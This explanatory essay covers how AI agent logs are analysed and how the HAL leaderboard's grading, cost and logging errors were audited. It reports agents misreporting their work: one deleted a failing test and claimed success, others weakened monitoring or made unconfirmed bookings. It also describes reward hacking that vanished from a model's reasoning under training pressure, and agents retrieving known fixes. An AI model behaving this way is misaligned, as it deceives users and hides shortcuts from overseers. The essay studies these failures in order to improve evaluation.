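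Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 logs for a particular behaviour. Reviewers read 50 of the flagged logs and confirm 45, which suggests 90 correct flags. They also read 90 of the 900 unflagged logs and find the behaviour in two, which suggests about 20 missed cases. Precision is 0.90, and recall is 90 / (90 + 20), or about 0.82. Without the sample of unflagged logs, the researchers would have reported 100 cases, or perhaps 90, instead of the best estimate of 110.

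Dubois and colleagues' own example is agents refusing cybersecurity tasks, which can make a model look less capable than it is. The researchers first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this failed because the agents refused in too many ways. A language model with a four-category rubric did much better, agreeing with human labels on 99% of 400 samples.

That result is impressive, but the question was fairly easy, since a refusal is usually obvious. One researcher supplied the labels, and the team used the validation results to refine the rubric before comparing it with the same set again, so the second comparison did not test the rubric on new data. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation sample and the loss of accuracy on very long logs among the open questions.

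### Objections to log analysis

These faults could also be seen as a reason to build better benchmarks. If TAU-bench had contained correct gold answers, nobody would have needed to search the logs for wrong ones. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every route a capable agent will take through a long task. CORE-Bench supports their doubt, because its developers had manually checked every paper's results and the faults still came to light only when a much stronger agent became available. Log reading also improves benchmarks, because developers can permanently fix a fault once they find it in a log.

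Others hold that only outcomes matter, because an agent that solves a problem by an unexpected route has still solved it, and separate tests can look for serious mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that copied its answer from a public dataset won't be able to do that when a customer asks a new question.

This argument is convincing for shortcuts that exist only inside the benchmark, but less so for some of the harmful errors in HAL. A charge to the wrong card changes the final database, so a grader could mark it as worse than a harmless failure without reading the conversation. Logs are necessary for catching errors that don't show in the result, such as making the correct booking without the user's confirmation.

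The most practical objection is that AI readers of logs make mistakes too, so their grading can also be unreliable. Reading million-token logs several times is also expensive, and an evaluator might learn more from extra runs of the agent. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a model has to read each log only a few times.

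In their own results, the models helped narrow the search for faulty tasks, but people had to make the decision. People had judged 25 tasks faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.96. Relying on GPT-5 alone, the team would have thrown out 12 good tasks. Both models flagged Mia Li's booking, which both groups of human reviewers considered sound. Dong and colleagues had a similar experience, with their two models disagreeing about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs.

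### When the reasoning stops mentioning the shortcut

Even with better judges, the evidence can disappear from the log. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially important because intentions often show there first. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described what happened when training put pressure on that text. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

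During the run, words associated with reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, though it doesn't show what caused the increase in shortcuts.

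If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

The finding is a stronger argument against reading only an agent's reasoning than against reading its logs. Google could still detect the shortcuts in the solutions, just as the HAL team could see made-up values in an agent's code. A scanner that depends on an agent stating its intentions is much less reliable, especially if developers have trained the model not to state them.

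### Logs from real work

All of these studies used benchmarks or training runs. Outside them, there is often no gold answer or score, and a log may be the only detailed record of what an agent did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied Transluce's methods to about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work.

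Zhang looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of software tests deleted one that kept failing, noted the deletion in its reasoning and then told the user it had converted the tests. A language model judged each session with a rubric and rated a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to reverse. Zhang also measured how often agents weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission, and found that severe cases were rare.

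Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, which Transluce's summary rounds to "around 2%", and in 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The combined rate was about 1% of all the sessions judged. The two collections differ in their users and projects, and Zhang warns against comparing models because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Zhang designed the rubric mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some. Even at 1.8%, a company that runs 1,000 similar sessions a day could expect about 18 severe cases among them.

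## The 2026 audit of HAL and the debate over leaderboard reporting

In 2026 Yangze Liu, of Shandong University, looked for faults in HAL's own software, whereas the log readers described so far had looked for them in the agents or the tasks. Liu decrypted the published logs for five of the nine benchmarks and recomputed scores and costs from them, without running an agent or calling a model. Liu found three errors, in the grading, the costs and the logs themselves.

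### Runs that nobody graded

HAL's leaderboard for TAU-bench Airline compares Tool-Calling, a scaffold specific to the benchmark, with the Generalist, the HAL team's general-purpose scaffold. Nine models ran in both. On the 41 tasks whose gold answer involves looking up or changing something in the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower, so a general-purpose agent seemed to do much worse on a specialised job.

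TAU-bench computes a reward only when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent transfers the customer to a human or because the simulated customer replies with a stop signal, as in Mia Li's booking. The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply to that message with the stop signal, and when it doesn't, the grader never compares the databases and the harness records a zero.

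The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu replayed the agent's actions from the ungraded runs and applied the benchmark's own rule to the result. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Per 100 runs, and assuming that the 51% holds for these 41 tasks, the correction looks like this:

| Generalist runs | As published | After regrading |
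|---|---|---|
| Graded and passed | 30 | 43 |
| Graded and failed | 21 | 57 |
| Never graded, stored as failures | 49 | 0 |

Of the 49 ungraded runs, 13 (about 27%) were passes, compared with 30 of the 51 graded runs (59%). Dropping the ungraded runs and reporting 59% would have been a bigger mistake than HAL's.

Most of the 13 points come from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the database, for instance when the customer wants something the policy forbids. On such a task, an agent that gave up early gets the same grade as one that correctly refused. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. These five points are the best-supported part of the correction, because each of the 23 newly passed runs contains the required change among the agent's own tool calls. Liu doesn't give Tool-Calling's accuracy on those tasks alone,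 so the two scaffolds may not perform equally on them.

The tie is also an average over quite different results. After regrading, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about ten points better in the Generalist, while the other seven models still did at least slightly worse, o3 by 11 points. With 40 to 82 runs per model, most of these differences could be due to chance. The regraded scores also depend on the quality of the tasks, and Liu did not try to correct the known faults in about half of the airline tasks. HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* also mentions these faults.

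The missing grades may also explain part of Claude Opus 4.1's drop from 54% to 32% with more reasoning, one of the largest drops in HAL's earlier comparison of reasoning settings. Both runs used the Generalist. On the 41 tasks, regrading raised the model's average over the two runs from 0.37 to 0.50. Liu doesn't separate the two settings, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point drop remains.

### Costs counted twice

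The cost error comes from the way HAL logs model calls. Some scaffolds call a model through an intermediate software library. For these, the logging tool makes one record for the library's call and another, nested inside it, for the request to the model's provider. Both records contain the same response and token count, and HAL added the two counts together.

Liu checked 134 runs and found that the reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 and correct in 46. In total, reported costs were 36.5% too high. Doubling every row would not have changed the ranking by cost, but the error varies by scaffold and provider.

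HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.1 in the Tool-Calling scaffold at $149.98 with high reasoning and $69.78 without it. Liu found that the first run cost $74.99, half the listed amount. If the $69.78 figure is correct, high reasoning raised the cost by about 7%, whereas the listed figures imply an increase of more than 100%. The table doesn't show which of its costs are doubled.

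Large cost differences remain. On SciCode, Princeton University's *HAL* home page lists two agents with 9.2% accuracy, one at $111.11 and the other at $1.74. The cheaper one belongs to a group of runs that Liu found to be correct. Even if $111.11 is twice the true cost, that agent still cost about 32 times as much.

### Actions the agent never took

The third error matters most to anyone who reads logs. TAU-bench keeps a list of every action carried out in its simulated airline. To compute a reward, the grader resets the database and carries out the gold answer in the same simulation, which adds the gold actions to the list. HAL then stored the whole list, including the gold actions, as the agent's actions.

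Suppose an agent had found no suitable flight for Mia Li and given up, and she had ended the conversation. The stored list could still contain the correct booking, paid with the $250 certificate and $5 on the right card, next to a score of zero. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the complete gold answer.

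Cutting off the end of each list doesn't always remove the gold actions. If the agent transferred the customer to a human, the harness sent its closing message after the grader had run, so the gold actions are in the middle of the list. Liu's first analysis, posted in September, looked for them only at the end and missed 73 Generalist runs. Liu later separated the agent's actions from the gold actions by matching the list against the tool calls in the model's logged output, which the grader doesn't change.

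Liu's audit does not show that this error affected HAL's 2025 log review. That review used logs of model calls, which did not contain the duplicate records that inflated the costs. The error is more likely to affect someone who downloads the archives and uses them to count actions, look for wrong charges or train a model.

The audit supports the claim that scores hide a lot, since nobody could have found these errors from the leaderboard alone. But it shows that publishing logs isn't enough. Kapoor and colleagues had presented their shared harness as "eliminating common implementation bugs", and the logs had been public for almost 11 months when Liu reported the errors. Finding them required a recalculation, and searching the logs for bad behaviour might never have revealed them. Liu concludes that readers can trust a log as a record of the agent's behaviour only when it identifies the author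 of every entry.

### How the HAL team responded

Liu reported the errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and had added notices, dated 5 October, to the leaderboard. In the notices, the team explains that some costs are too high by varying amounts and that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound. It also tells users to remove the grader's actions before treating the recorded actions as the agent's.

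As of 3 November, the team had not changed the numbers or the archives, or recalculated the costs. It had archived HAL's code repository in July, which makes corrections less likely. On 16 November the home page still showed the old scores and costs for the top three airline agents. Someone who downloaded the logs before October, or copied a cost into a paper, will not see the notices.

### What a leaderboard should publish

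Liu proposes that leaderboards print a few extra figures, each of which would have exposed one of the errors:

- The graded fraction is the share of runs that reached the grader. "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.79.
- The cost multiplier is the usage in all records divided by the usage in the outermost records only. A value of exactly two indicates double counting.
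- A label on every recorded action states whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader produced it.
- The version of the grader and of the task data accompanies every score, with a list of changes whenever someone regrades old runs.

The last proposal comes from Liu's audit of a second leaderboard, for τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. After the benchmark's developers corrected the grader for banking tasks and announced the change, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In another case, the regrading software misread four files of telecom runs and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points. It printed warnings about individual calls but reported the new scores without raising an error.

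Members of the HAL team had reached a similar view. According to Liu, their October 2026 survey *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Felix Chen, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, describes harnesses and automatic graders as "new surfaces for scrutiny" and recommends version control for every part of a benchmark. It also cites HAL's standardised cost reporting, where Liu found the doubled costs, as a good example of shared infrastructure.

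The treatment of missing runs is a problem beyond HAL. *Rollout Cards*, published in May 2026 by Charlie Masters and colleagues, examined 50 code repositories. According to Liu, none of them reported how many runs had failed or been skipped, and changing the reporting rule alone could reverse a ranking.

Benchmarks published in November 2026 still follow different rules for interrupted attempts. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of spreadsheet work, leaves out attempts that end in a provider failure or a time-out. *Learning by Doing* (2026) counts an empty response from the provider as a failure, and *EverydayBench* (2026) repeats interrupted attempts until one finishes. If an agent passes 60 of 100 attempts, fails 30 and loses 10 because the provider returned nothing, it scores 60% if the lost attempts count as failures and about 67% if they are left out. Repeating them would also give about 67%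 if the new attempts go as well as the others.

Each rule is defensible, although leaving out time-outs favours slow agents. Readers need to know which rule applies and how many attempts it affects, and they often can't find out. The leaderboard for *sudo L7* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives one model a pass rate that is impossible with the standard 180 attempts, and omits the number actually used. Epoch AI reports that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The 23 missing problems could change each model's score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

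The computer that runs the agent can affect scores as much as the missing attempts. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with six different allocations of computing resources. Agents scored six percentage points higher with the most generous allocation than with the tightest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, agents solved problems they couldn't solve before, which changed what the benchmark measured. Another summary, samsen-knowledge's *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, recommends scepticism about gaps below three points unless the setups are documented.

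Chance also produces score differences of a similar size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Most of HAL's scores come from single runs.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Jatin Ganhotra (2026) calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

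Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and stopped recommending for the strongest models in February 2026. OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. But OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate old scores to exclude the broken tasks.

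An audit trail of this kind would have helped with TAU-bench's wrong gold answers but not with the ungraded runs, because a run on a sound task still gets a false zero if it is never graded. Liu's proposed figures would complement the audit trail by showing how many runs were graded. They would not reveal wrong gold answers, since a leaderboard could report that it graded 100% of its runs even if it graded half of them against faulty answers.

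### Is pass or fail too coarse?

Even with all of these disclosures, the score would still be a count of passes. Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that this count is the problem on many benchmarks. They rescored published runs from eight of them. On ALE-Bench, a programming contest, the ten best agents have different contest scores, but all ten tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents in the top ten differ in score by less than the errors in the tests.

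Hu and colleagues propose partial credit on a logarithmic scale, with cost reported separately. If the task is to speed up a program, going from two to four times as fast would earn as much credit as going from four to eight times. The score has upper and lower limits and is measured relative to dated reference points. When Hu and colleagues reran Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on the quantity the tests had discarded.

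This suits tasks that produce a number, such as a speed or a contest score. It is harder to apply to an airline booking, where someone would first have to decide how much worse a wrong charge is than an unfinished reservation. Another option is to publish the reasons for failure next to the average, and Steunebrink (2026) recommends such diagnostic results in *How to Create a Benchmark*. In an example from Hugging Face, the model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times at a task that involved fitting curves to laboratory data. According to a Korean summary of the company's guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), 11 of those runs had produced no results file and only two had fitted the data wrongly, a difference that was visible in the logs but not in the score.

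### The case for simple scores

A table of passes and failures is still easy to make and reuse. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tested ways to estimate an agent's score from a fraction of a benchmark's tasks, using only published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark. That kind of research needs the same simple outcome for every agent and task, and it would take much more work if someone had to interpret each log.

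Replacing a fixed rule with a language model's judgement can also make evaluation worse. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of τ²-bench, a judge based on gpt-4.1-mini passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's own grader had failed. Some of those failures may have been the grader's mistakes, but a company that relied on this judge would have concluded that nearly every run had succeeded.

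Liu also accepts that leaderboards are still "rough guides" despite these errors, because none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger. Readers who only want to know whether newer models are better than those of two years ago can probably ignore a doubled cost. The errors matter for closer decisions, such as whether to pay for a specialised scaffold, and HAL presents its results by scaffold and cost so that readers can make them.

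Publishing everything also carries a risk, because logs can contain the answers. The coding company Cursor reviewed successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the project's history was sealed and internet access was restricted. Those fixes came from public code, not released logs, but an agent could use a log that contains a correct solution in the same way. HAL's encryption offers limited protection because the public decryption script contains the passphrase.

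Hugging Face's guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) points out that keeping everything private makes mistakes harder to find. Liu could not have done the audit without HAL's logs. But some of the proposed disclosures, such as a graded fraction, a cost multiplier or a version number, give away no answers, so even a leaderboard with private tasks and logs could publish them.
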